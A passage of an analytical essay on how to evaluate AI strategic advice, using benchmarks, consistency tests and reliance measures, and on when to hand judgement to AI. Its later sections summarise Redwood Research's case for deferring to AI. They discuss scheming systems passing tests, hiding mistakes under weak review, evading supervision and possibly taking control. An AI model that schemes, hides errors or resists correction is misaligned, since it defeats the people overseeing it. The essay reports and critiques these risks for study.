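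Even modest leakage distorts a score. Suppose a model correctly judges 60 per cent of the cases it doesn't recognise and 95 per cent of those it does. If it recognises three cases in ten, it will score about 70 per cent. Evaluators can avoid this by using only events from after the model's training data ended, as the Kickstarter study did, but few big decisions produce results before developers replace the model. If the model can search the web, evaluators must also block pages written or edited after the decision.

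The model's advice would have mattered most where it disagrees with the original decision, but a replay is also least informative in those cases, because nobody saw what the alternative would have led to.

### Simulated markets

A simulation can play out any choice in an hour, including those that real leaders reject. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) built a benchmark for the *Strategy Science* special issue from a simulation called Back Bay Battery. It is an exercise for business students in which the player runs a battery company for eight simulated years.

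At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue and a new type brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget too small to fund every project. Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the established battery. The new battery needs several years of research before it sells well, but its sales can then grow very fast.

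Allen and McDonald first checked whether six models could already describe the exercise and explain how to win, and four could. The researchers then renamed the company, its batteries and its customers, and rewrote the background. None of the six gave useful advice about the exercise under its new name.

They tested 34 models on the disguised version and compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. Scores generally rose from the earliest models to OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, which scored highest and beat the students' average. More advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the students. GPT-5 made high profits from the established battery but neglected the new one. The simulation also ended some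 runs early because the model missed its sales forecasts or lost too much money. The journal accepted the paper in December 2025, so the results don't cover newer models.

Part of the decline may come from how the researchers defined success. The prompt did not say whether to pursue profit or growth, and two of the three measures were about revenue. A company's owners might have been content with GPT-5's profits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly and still trailed the best scores from the original prompt. The same instruction made o3-mini overspend on the new battery and do much worse.

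The main flaw of any simulation is that its rules may be wrong. The rules of Payne's war game, for example, may have been wrong to reward escalation. Clayton Christensen, who helped design the battery simulation, was famous for arguing that successful companies fail by neglecting new technologies. In the simulation, the new battery pays off if the player funds the right research for long enough. A high score therefore partly shows that a player acts on Christensen's theory, which the MBA students had been studying in their course. In a market where the new battery never worked, ignoring it would have been the best strategy. A better benchmark would include some runs where the new technology fails, with warning signs, and test whether the models detect those signs.

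The special issue's other benchmark, from *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2025), tests only one step in strategic reasoning, which is matching business problems to precedents, as described earlier. A test this narrow gives a clear score without waiting for any company's results, but someone must first decide which matches are valid. The test also leaves out everything a strategist does after finding a precedent.

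### Expert grading

Experts can grade a plan as soon as it is written, along with the rejected alternatives. But they may mistake polish for quality. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On one business case, the consultants had to make sense of messy information about a company. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, but their write-ups received higher marks for quality.

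The researchers could detect this mistake only because the case had a correct answer. A panel judging real takeover proposals has no such answer to check against, so if it preferred an AI's proposal, it might be making the same mistake. Current models are right more often than GPT-4 was, but they also write more persuasively, so it is unclear whether the problem has eased or worsened.

Evaluators can reduce the influence of presentation by putting every plan into the same plain format before the experts see it. They can also include a few well-written plans with a serious flaw, without telling the experts. If the experts give those plans high marks, their other grades don't deserve much weight.

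### Asking the same question in different ways

An evaluator can test advice for consistency without knowing the outcome or consulting an expert, for example by swapping the order of two options or asking which is worse instead of which is better. These changes shouldn't affect the recommendation, so if it changes, the model had no firm basis for it. The main flaw of these tests is that a model can pass them by giving the same wrong answer each time.

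In September 2026, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, proposed a procedure based on such tests for choices between two options with no known correct answer. By "epistemic warrant" they mean how widely a recommendation has support, from the exact question asked to more specific and related ones. One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The procedure has four steps:

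1. Ask the model the same question ten more times.
2. Reword the question without changing the decision, for example by swapping the options. In the main tests there were about four such versions of each question.
3. Ask eight more specific versions, such as which device is better for engineering students.
4. Ask eight broader or related versions, such as which is better for high-school students.

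Another LLM writes the new versions. Each recommendation is categorized by the first step at which it changes, even once. The last two columns show how many of 100 everyday questions fell into each category for a recent model and for a small, older one.

| Category | When the recommendation changes | What the user should find out | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warrant | On repeating or rewording | Whether the advice has any basis | 25 | 78 |
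| Conditional | In a more specific version | Which version fits her situation | 26 | 8 |
| Basic | Only in a broader or related version | Whether she is applying the advice too widely | 13 | 5 |
| Strong | Never | Nothing that these tests reveal | 36 | 9 |

Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to check the categories against, so they looked for indirect evidence. They asked members of the public the same 100 questions, with about 21 people answering each. Recommendations tended to fall in higher categories on questions where people agreed more with one another. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models, and weak for the seventh, a small Llama model.

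The categories also showed problems that were not apparent from the models' stated confidence. One question was whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4 mini's stated confidence in its answer was 100 per cent, but its answer changed when the researchers repeated and reworded the question.

They also tested six models on 40 questions whose categories experts had set or checked in advance. Each model's categories exactly matched the experts' on 30 to 60 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received the top category on all ten questions that the experts had placed there. On the 30 questions for which the experts preferred one option, every recommendation categorised above "no warrant" matched the experts' choice. This is the most encouraging result, though many of the weaker models' recommendations were categorised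 as "no warrant".

Public agreement is an unreliable measure of truth. People split roughly 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental damage for the same amount of energy, though the evidence is clear. Measuring agreement also can't catch a popular mistake. A model that recommended long-term growth to every company, including one about to run out of cash, would be categorized as "strong" on that advice. Vardi and Sedoc call such a model "stubborn" and suggest checking beforehand that a model doesn't get the same category on very different questions. But that check could miss a model that is stubborn on only one subject. The procedure would be stricter if it also included the test suggested earlier for trendslop, which changes a fact in a way that ought to reverse the answer.

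Counting a single reversal as a failure creates the opposite problem, because sound advice can then fail by chance. A model that gives a sound recommendation but slips at random on 2 per cent of answers has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one slip in the 14 or so questions of the first two steps. The advice would then get "no warrant", and a longer test would make that result more likely.

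The procedure may be most useful for finding out what to check. Suppose an LLM tells the cabinet to refuse the ultimatum but reverses its advice when told that the neighbour's landing ships have left port. The cabinet's staff then know to check whether the ships have left before relying on the advice.

### Asking a later AI for the grade

The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen suggests letting later, more trusted AI systems grade today's strategies, while forecasters predict those grades now. If forecasters expected an AI in 2031 to give a refusal 45 out of 100 and a week's withdrawal 70, the cabinet could use those predictions straight away. The later AI could also grade the reply the cabinet rejected. It wouldn't have to grade every strategy, because forecasters who didn't know which ones it would pick would have a reason to predict all the grades carefully.

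This method assumes that later AI will deserve more trust than today's. If future systems are only more persuasive, forecasters will be predicting persuasive but mistaken judgments. Forecasters would also have an incentive to match any bias they expected in the grader. If they thought the AI of 2031 would favour caution, they would rate cautious strategies highly whether or not caution was wise.

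The grader would also need a record of what the cabinet knew and wanted. Without it, the grader could easily mark down a sensible gamble because it failed, and the score would again depend partly on luck. Even a grader that reasons better would still have to estimate what would have followed from the rejected reply, because that outcome was never observed. Finally, forecasters must care about a reward that is years away and believe they will receive it.

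A small trial could test part of the idea by having forecasters predict how next year's models will grade a set of current business plans. Accurate predictions would show that the grades are predictable, but not that they are right.

### Measuring how people use advice

A ministry needs practice questions with known answers to test its officials as well as its AI. Each official answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Her rate of correct acceptance is the share of right advice she follows in her second answer, and her rate of correct rejection is the share of wrong advice she rejects there.

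Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 70 of them. Her final answer matches the AI's on 63 of those 70, so her rate of correct acceptance is 90 per cent. She rejects only 12 of the 30 wrong recommendations, or 40 per cent, but she had already given the same wrong answer herself on 14 of those 30 questions.

Other researchers count only the questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed. On the 16 wrong recommendations that contradicted her, the official kept her right answer 12 times, or 75 per cent. On the 25 right recommendations that contradicted her, she switched to the AI's answer 18 times, or 72 per cent. This count makes her look much better at resisting bad advice, and worse at using good advice, than the first two figures do.

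*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found no single agreed approach. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Ten used the "appropriateness" view, which counts only disagreements. The other two used the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The same behaviour can be labelled very differently under the three views.

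| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

An official who corrects her mistake because of the AI is therefore relying on it appropriately in one study and over-relying on it in another. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that the appropriateness view defines appropriate reliance only when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Many of the combinations in the meta-analysis described earlier would not meet that condition. Rates of over-reliance can be compared between studies only if the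 studies define it the same way. These rates are also weak evidence about ministers, because 20 of the 22 studies used lay people.

### Following advice too often, or at the wrong times

All three views judge a choice by whether the advice turned out to be right, so an official who follows recommendations with a 90 per cent chance of being right will look over-reliant one time in ten. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a person's results with what a perfectly rational person could expect from the same information. It defines reliance as how often someone follows the AI when it disagrees with their first answer.

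Suppose an official and an AI disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 18 of the 20 questions about trade, but on only 6 of the 20 about how foreign leaders will behave. Always following the AI would give 24 right answers and always ignoring it would give 16, so the baseline is 24. A rational person who knew this pattern would follow the AI on trade and keep her own answers about leaders. She would follow the AI half the time and get 18 + 14 = 32 right, which is the benchmark.

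Imagine two officials who fall short of that benchmark:

- Anna also follows the AI half the time, but chooses when to do so at random. She averages 20 right answers, which is 12 below the benchmark and worse than always following the AI. Her reliance is at the ideal level, so the whole shortfall is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the cost of failing to tell good advice from bad.
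- Beth follows the AI on all 20 trade questions and on 10 of the questions about leaders. She gets 28 right. She relies on the AI too much, but this costs her only 4 answers, which is her reliance loss.

Telling Beth to trust the AI less would help her but not Anna, who needs to learn which subjects the AI is good at.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three older experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They relied on the AI too much, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing by adding human judgement. Guo and colleagues concluded that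 this experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

The framework still requires questions with known answers, so a ministry can apply it to exercises and short-term forecasts but not directly to a decision about war. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every question is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the rational person knew which answer would be right, which overstates the discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar questions instead.

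### What would a real trial need?

These tests measure advice and reliance separately, but a leader also wants to know whether using AI leads to better decisions in practice. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises Karim Lakhani's call for clinical trials of AI in the organisations that use it. Allen and McDonald describe an early step, in which researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop products with or without a GPT-4 tool. Experts rated the solutions from people with the tool 0.37 standard deviations higher. Random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused the difference, but the ratings are expert judgements and don't show how well the solutions would work in practice.

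A trial that measured outcomes would need an organisation that makes many similar decisions, such as an investment fund. The fund should randomly assign whole committees to work with or without AI, because a committee that used AI on one proposal would apply what it learned to the next. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would take about 390 independent decisions in each group. If each committee made ten decisions and the results within a committee were slightly correlated (0.1), it would take about 740 decisions in each group.

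The fund would also have to do several things before the trial began:

- define success and set a date for measuring it
- require each member to record a first view before seeing any advice
- keep the AI model and its instructions fixed
- stop the committees without AI from consulting chatbots privately
- arrange for people who don't know which committees used AI to judge the results.

The fund should follow the companies it rejected as well as those it funded. The rejected companies' results would partly show how those investments would have turned out, although a company may do worse without the fund's money than with it.

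The results could take three years, and the model would be obsolete by then. A fund would therefore learn more by testing a way of working that it could keep when it changed models, such as tracing the claims that matter most. Before the results arrive, it could also take measurements that *Can AI Do Strategy?* recommends, including how many new options the committees considered and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

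A foreign ministry could test AI advice through randomized trials on smaller decisions that it makes often, such as aid grants, and by putting its own officials through crisis exercises with and without AI. Because it can't issue ultimatums at random, it would have to judge how far these results apply to a real crisis, where the stakes are higher and the opponent isn't following a script.

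## When should people hand strategic judgement over to AI?

Even if an AI adviser passes all of these tests, its users must still decide how much authority to give it. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that four conditions will govern how fast organisations hand over authority. People must be able to score the AI's decisions credibly and repeatedly, contain or reverse its errors, state what a good result is, and assign responsibility for what it does.

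The essay also describes four tiers of authority, which follow a human strategist's career from analyst to chief executive. A supermarket chain could in principle use AI at every tier.

| Tier | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Summarises rivals' prices and customers' complaints | Make every decision |
| Associate | Proposes five responses to a discount rival opening nearby | Choose one, or none |
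| Unit manager | Changes prices daily, by at most 5 per cent | Set the limits and audit the results |
| Chief executive | Decides to buy another chain for £300 million | Grant the authority beforehand and answer for the result |

Daily pricing meets the four conditions fairly well. The chain can compare shops that use the AI's prices with shops that don't, and it can restore an old price the next morning. The 5 per cent limit caps the damage, and a pricing manager can audit the system. The chain needs to choose the AI's aim with some care, because people and machines tend to game any measure that becomes a target. An AI told to maximise weekly profit might raise the price of bread and milk and lose the chain its regular customers over the following year.

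The takeover does badly on all four. Its results will take several years to arrive, and nobody will see how the chain would have done without it. The directors can't hand the company back, and selling it again could lose them much of the price. They may also disagree about the aim, since a founder may want to keep control while other shareholders want the highest share price. The directors are formally responsible to shareholders whatever software they use, but they would be answering for a judgement they didn't make.

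Suppose the pricing system makes 1,000 decisions a week, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and each mistake costs £500. The chain loses £25,000 a week and has 50 mistakes it can study to find the fault. If the chain wastes half of the £300 million it pays for a takeover, it loses as much as it would from about 115 years of pricing mistakes, and it has only one case to learn from.

The conditions are a good guide to where an AI system can earn authority, but people would not necessarily decide better where they aren't met. Takeovers decided by a human board are just as hard to evaluate and reverse, though shareholders have the advantage of being able to question the board's members and vote them out. Organisations also don't always wait for the conditions to hold. Krafton followed most of a chatbot's plan for a dispute worth up to $250 million, although the plan met hardly any of the conditions.

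The essay suggests that boards could eventually give AI the authority of a chief executive if they had stress tests, clear liability rules, and scorecards showing each system's biases and appetite for risk. Such a scorecard would be much more reliable for pricing than for takeovers, because takeovers are rare and the available tests can show little about rare decisions.

### Advice that is right but hard to explain

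A good decision also has to persuade the people who carry it out. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) describes an episode of *Star Trek* in which Data, an android, commands a ship and makes life-and-death decisions without explaining them. A subordinate challenges him and appreciates the strategy only after seeing it work. When a government orders a mobilisation, its generals have to decide whether they believe in the decision before they can see the result.

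In Gans's model, a manager who doesn't have to obey a strategist follows the recommendation with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgement. Her chance of making the right decision is

**a × s + (1 − a) × m**

where a is the chance that she follows the recommendation, s is the strategist's accuracy and m is her own. Suppose an AI strategist is right 85 per cent of the time, a human strategist 75 per cent and the manager 50 per cent. If she follows the AI 40 per cent of the time and the human 90 per cent, she decides correctly 64 per cent of the time with the AI and 72.5 per cent with the human. The less accurate strategist gets better results. The gap widens when a plan needs several departments to act together. If three managers each follow the AI 40 per cent of the time, independently, all three follow it in only 6 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for the human.

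A company could give the AI formal authority, requiring managers to carry out its decisions. Gans argues that managers will follow a good AI anyway when there is plenty of data, and that its decisions are not worth imposing when there is very little. Formal authority therefore adds most in between, where the AI is fairly good but managers are not yet convinced. Gans calls his paper a thought experiment, and he assumes that AI is strong with data and weak where judgement matters, without measuring either.

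The model also treats managers as equally likely to refuse good and bad advice. But a manager who knows her region may reject mainly the bad recommendations, and forcing her to comply would then remove a safeguard.

Better explanations might persuade managers to agree without forcing them. Gans points out that an AI could explain its strategy to every regional manager at once, which no chief executive can do. But an LLM can also explain a bad plan convincingly, so managers would still need reasons they can check.

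*Can AI Do Strategy?* observes that organisations often demand explanations for audits, accountability and legitimacy rather than to improve the decision. A decision is legitimate if the people it burdens have good reason to accept who made it and how. Suppose a minister rations fuel on an AI system's advice and can say only that the system is usually right. Even if rationing is the right policy, voters can't dispute her reasons and the opposition can't ask what would change her mind. Governments already act on secret intelligence, so public explanation isn't always essential. But in those cases some official has seen the evidence, understands the argument and can lose her job over it, whereas no official is in that position when nobody understands the AI's recommendation.

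Handing over judgement may also leave fewer people able to take it back. The essay's tiers follow a human career, and people usually learn strategy by doing the junior work. If the supermarket chain gives AI the jobs of analyst, associate and unit manager, it can keep a human chief executive for now, but it has stopped training her successors. The directors may not notice for ten years, because the present executives learned the old way. There seems to be no long-term study of whether strategists lose skill like this, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The chain could have junior staff work through some decisions before they see the AI's answer. This would slow some work, but it would be wise at least for the kinds of decisions the chain expects people to keep making.

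### When events outrun human analysis

The supermarket chain can leave the takeover to its directors because a few weeks' delay seldom ruins it. Decisions about advanced AI may not allow this if AI systems start to do most AI research and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) makes the most detailed case for handing over in that situation. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and by deference it means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The argument has four main steps:

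1. As AI improves, a developer that refuses to defer to it on more and more decisions falls behind.
2. People eventually become unable to check the AI's work in the time available.
3. If developers are going to defer, they should do so to systems only slightly above the lowest level of ability that is enough for the job.
4. Those systems need not be perfect, because they can improve the judgement and trustworthiness of the systems that come after them.

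The claim about competition depends on how much human review slows down a fast AI system. Suppose a round of research takes an AI system one day and human reviewers nine. If a new model does its part ten times as fast, the round shrinks only from 10 days to 9.1. A rival that skips the review goes from 1 day to 0.1, so it now works 91 times as fast as a group that keeps the review, up from 10 times.

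The slowness of human decisions is a stronger reason to defer to AI on research than on strategy. A developer may review thousands of changes to its software in a month but make only a handful of decisions as large as releasing a new model, so spending three days on each of those decisions would barely slow it down. Redwood Research accepts that people could keep making the strategic choices for a while, but expects that they would later be too slow and would know too little about the AI systems' work to choose well.

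Checking the work of AI systems would be hard mostly because there would be so much of it. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. In one month, 10,000 such copies would do about 42,000 years of human work. Even if experts could check that work in a tenth of the time people would need to do it, 500 experts would need more than eight years. In research that depends on difficult concepts, checking may take nearly as long as doing the work. People could limit their checks to the claims that matter most, as the cabinet with 48 hours did, but choosing those claims requires understanding all of the work, so the AI would probably have to choose them.

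Redwood prefers handing over to the least capable AI systems that are good enough because it thinks they are less likely to be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge. These systems are also easier for people to supervise, and they would already work so fast that extra ability would save little time. The systems could later decide whether to hand over to more capable ones, after doing far more analysis than people could manage.

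The hope that such systems would improve their successors is the least certain step. Redwood calls the favourable case a "Basin of Good Deference". If each generation of AI removes a fifth of the faults in its predecessor's judgement, about a tenth of them remain after ten generations. If each generation adds a fifth instead, the faults grow about sixfold. Fairly small differences in the system that people first hand over to could determine which happens. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. It guesses, without a supporting calculation, that AI systems with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the dangers.

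### Conditions, tests and admitted risks

Beyond accuracy, Redwood's conditions require AI systems to accept correction and shutdown from a designated group of people and to be honest with that group. The systems' judgement must match that of leading human experts on questions that give little or no feedback. They must also stay reliable through work that would take people decades, even if they encounter ideas that nobody tested them on. People would still make longer-run choices about values, such as how to govern the world.

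One objection is that leading AI safety experts disagree deeply, so matching their judgement may not be enough. Redwood replies that several prominent researchers who disagree with one another would each have good enough judgement, and that poorer choices would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work five times slower. This seems too optimistic about some of the disagreements. If two experts differ on whether to build the next system at all, following the wrong one could do much more harm than slowing the work down.

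Redwood proposes several ways to test a system before handing over:

- Give it a problem from a field that people understand well, such as string theory, after training it only on material from before the main results.
- Ask it to reproduce or improve on difficult research that organisations have never published.
- Offer it an easy chance to get something it wants by breaking the rules.
- Train versions of it under weaker supervision, then use stricter reviewers to see how much worse they behave.
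- Run a trial project that lasts a fifth as long as the work it would do after the handover.

The main difficulty is finding out how the AI behaves on work people can't check, and testing under weaker supervision addresses this. Suppose developers train one version with reviewers who spend an hour on each task and another with reviewers who spend a day, and then experts spend a week judging both. If the two versions do equally well, that is some evidence that good behaviour does not depend on close checking. If the version trained with one-hour reviews has learned to hide its mistakes, developers should worry about how their best version behaves on work their best reviewers can't check.

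All these tests depend on developers having already dealt with scheming by some other means, since a scheming system would try to pass. Even without scheming, Redwood does not expect the tests to give high assurance. They can't include the most dangerous actions, such as building a more powerful AI, and Redwood expects testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. A system with good enough judgement might already be powerful enough to take control.

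Developers' incentives add to the danger. Deferring to AI sounds more frightening than training a stronger model, so a company may deny that it is deferring and never check whether its system is fit for the role. A system with sound judgement might tell its developers that they have been reckless, which would give them a reason to train it to keep quiet. Developers might also ignore its advice to slow down. Redwood gives the example of leaders who prefer a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent risk of an AI takeover, to a 20 per cent chance with no takeover risk.

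### How much AI research does AI already direct?

AI already does a good deal of the research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, although nearly all the figures come from the company itself. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. The report also describes a benchmark that tests whether AI can confirm a published paper's results by rerunning its code. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

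When AI writes code or reruns experiments, people still make most of the judgements, so a measure of how well it chooses what to try next is more relevant to strategic judgement. According to gentic.news, which summarises the same report, Anthropic compared the next step that people chose in research sessions with the one its best model would have chosen. The model's step was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These figures depend on how Anthropic decided which step was better. People can also usually tell whether the next step in an experiment was a good choice much sooner than they can judge a decision about which research to pursue for two years.

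Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, gentic.news reports. The median respondent estimated that a Claude model called Mythos Preview raised output about fourfold. This figure is self-reported, and people can produce four times as much while still deciding for themselves what to work on.

Anthropic also cites evidence from METR, an outside organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. But a long task is not necessarily a strategic one, because a person may have set its aim.

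In terms of the four tiers, Anthropic seems to use Claude mostly as a unit manager, which runs projects within limits, while people remain the chief executive. The Decoder reports that Anthropic places itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction. But the pressure Redwood describes is already visible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work, so each improvement in the model makes it more tempting to skip review.

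### An AI that warns against building the next one

AI might also help by advising people to pause AI development. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber's companion essay to his proposal for shared advisers, quotes Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk. Dai suggests making AI better at strategy so that it might recognise that rapidly building ever more capable successors is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. Developers might not do this unprompted because, according to Redwood, they have little commercial incentive to improve AI's judgement on questions with poor feedback.

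Dai's plan is for people who are fairly confident that AI systems near the human level share our aims but doubt that much stronger ones will. If they are wrong about the weaker systems, better strategic ability will help a misaligned system gain power. Suppose this ability raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if the system is trustworthy and lowers it by 30 points if it is not. Improving it is then worthwhile only if the chance that the system is trustworthy is above 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75 per cent. This is the action threshold from the earlier decision model, with trustworthiness in place of good conditions.

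People may gain little by handing strategic judgement over to an AI system, even a trustworthy one. Many capable people already warn against a race to build superintelligence, but they lack a way to make rivals stop together. An AI system's warning would add most if it included new evidence or a plan for an agreement that nobody had thought of. People could check either without trusting the system, so using such a warning would be much safer than deferring to the system completely.

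Goldhaber worries that biased developers or sycophantic models could suppress the warning, just as they could distort the advice of shared advisers. Different models could also give different warnings, leading cautious groups to slow down while others raced ahead. He proposes testing AI systems for good reasoning habits and giving them a shared body of knowledge to reason from. A comment on the essay raises a harder problem, which is that AI learns best where data are plentiful, and long-range strategy offers little. If good strategic judgement required a large advance in general ability, developing an AI that could give the warning could speed up what it was supposed to warn about.

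### What people could keep, delay or settle now

The most natural alternative to full deference is to let AI do the analysis while people keep the choices that depend on values or that nobody can reverse. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises the views of two scholars who lean this way. Mari Sako compares strategy to a profession with three stages (diagnosis, inference and treatment) and thinks treatment will be the hardest to automate because it needs judgement about a particular case. Jessica Hullman doubts that AI will replace strategists where someone must bring context, goals and values to framing a problem.

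Large strategic choices are rare, so making them takes people little time. Separating them from other work is harder. Redwood would leave long-run questions of value to people, but it notes that an AI managing the arrival of advanced AI would sometimes have to do tasks that depend heavily on value judgements. For example, if the AI lobbied a government for safety rules, someone would have to decide how persuasive to let it be. The people making the final decision, like any human reviewers of AI output, would also need their own evidence and time to use it.

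Developers and governments could also buy that time, which Redwood itself considers far better than deferring in a rush. Suppose a developer thinks a handover would go well with a probability of 60 per cent today and 80 per cent after another year of safety work. The danger of waiting is that a less careful rival causes a disaster first. The developer should wait as long as that risk is below

**1 − (chance now ÷ chance later)**

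which is 25 per cent here. If the risk is 40 per cent, handing over now is better. An agreement that cut it to 20 per cent would make waiting better, with an overall chance of success of 64 per cent. Redwood follows this logic to its end and says that, with little enough time left, deferring could make sense even to systems that are probably scheming.

The weak point is the estimate of the rival's risk. A company that wants to go ahead has an incentive to think its rivals reckless, and if every company reasons this way, each becomes the danger that the others cite. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. Anthropic argues that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. That is a fair argument against relying on one company's restraint, but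 it also suits a company that would rather not stop. A company with a clear lead could still use a short pause to run better tests.

People can also decide which questions must be answered before more capable AI arrives and leave the rest for later. Suppose settling how to share resources in space is worth 100 units, and there is a 90 per cent chance that trustworthy AI will settle it in time. Working on it now is then worth about 10 units. Deciding who may shut down a powerful AI system might be worth only 40 units, but it should come first because it can't wait until after the handover. People also need to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a handover and who has the right to approve one, because they can't leave those questions to an AI they have not yet decided to trust.
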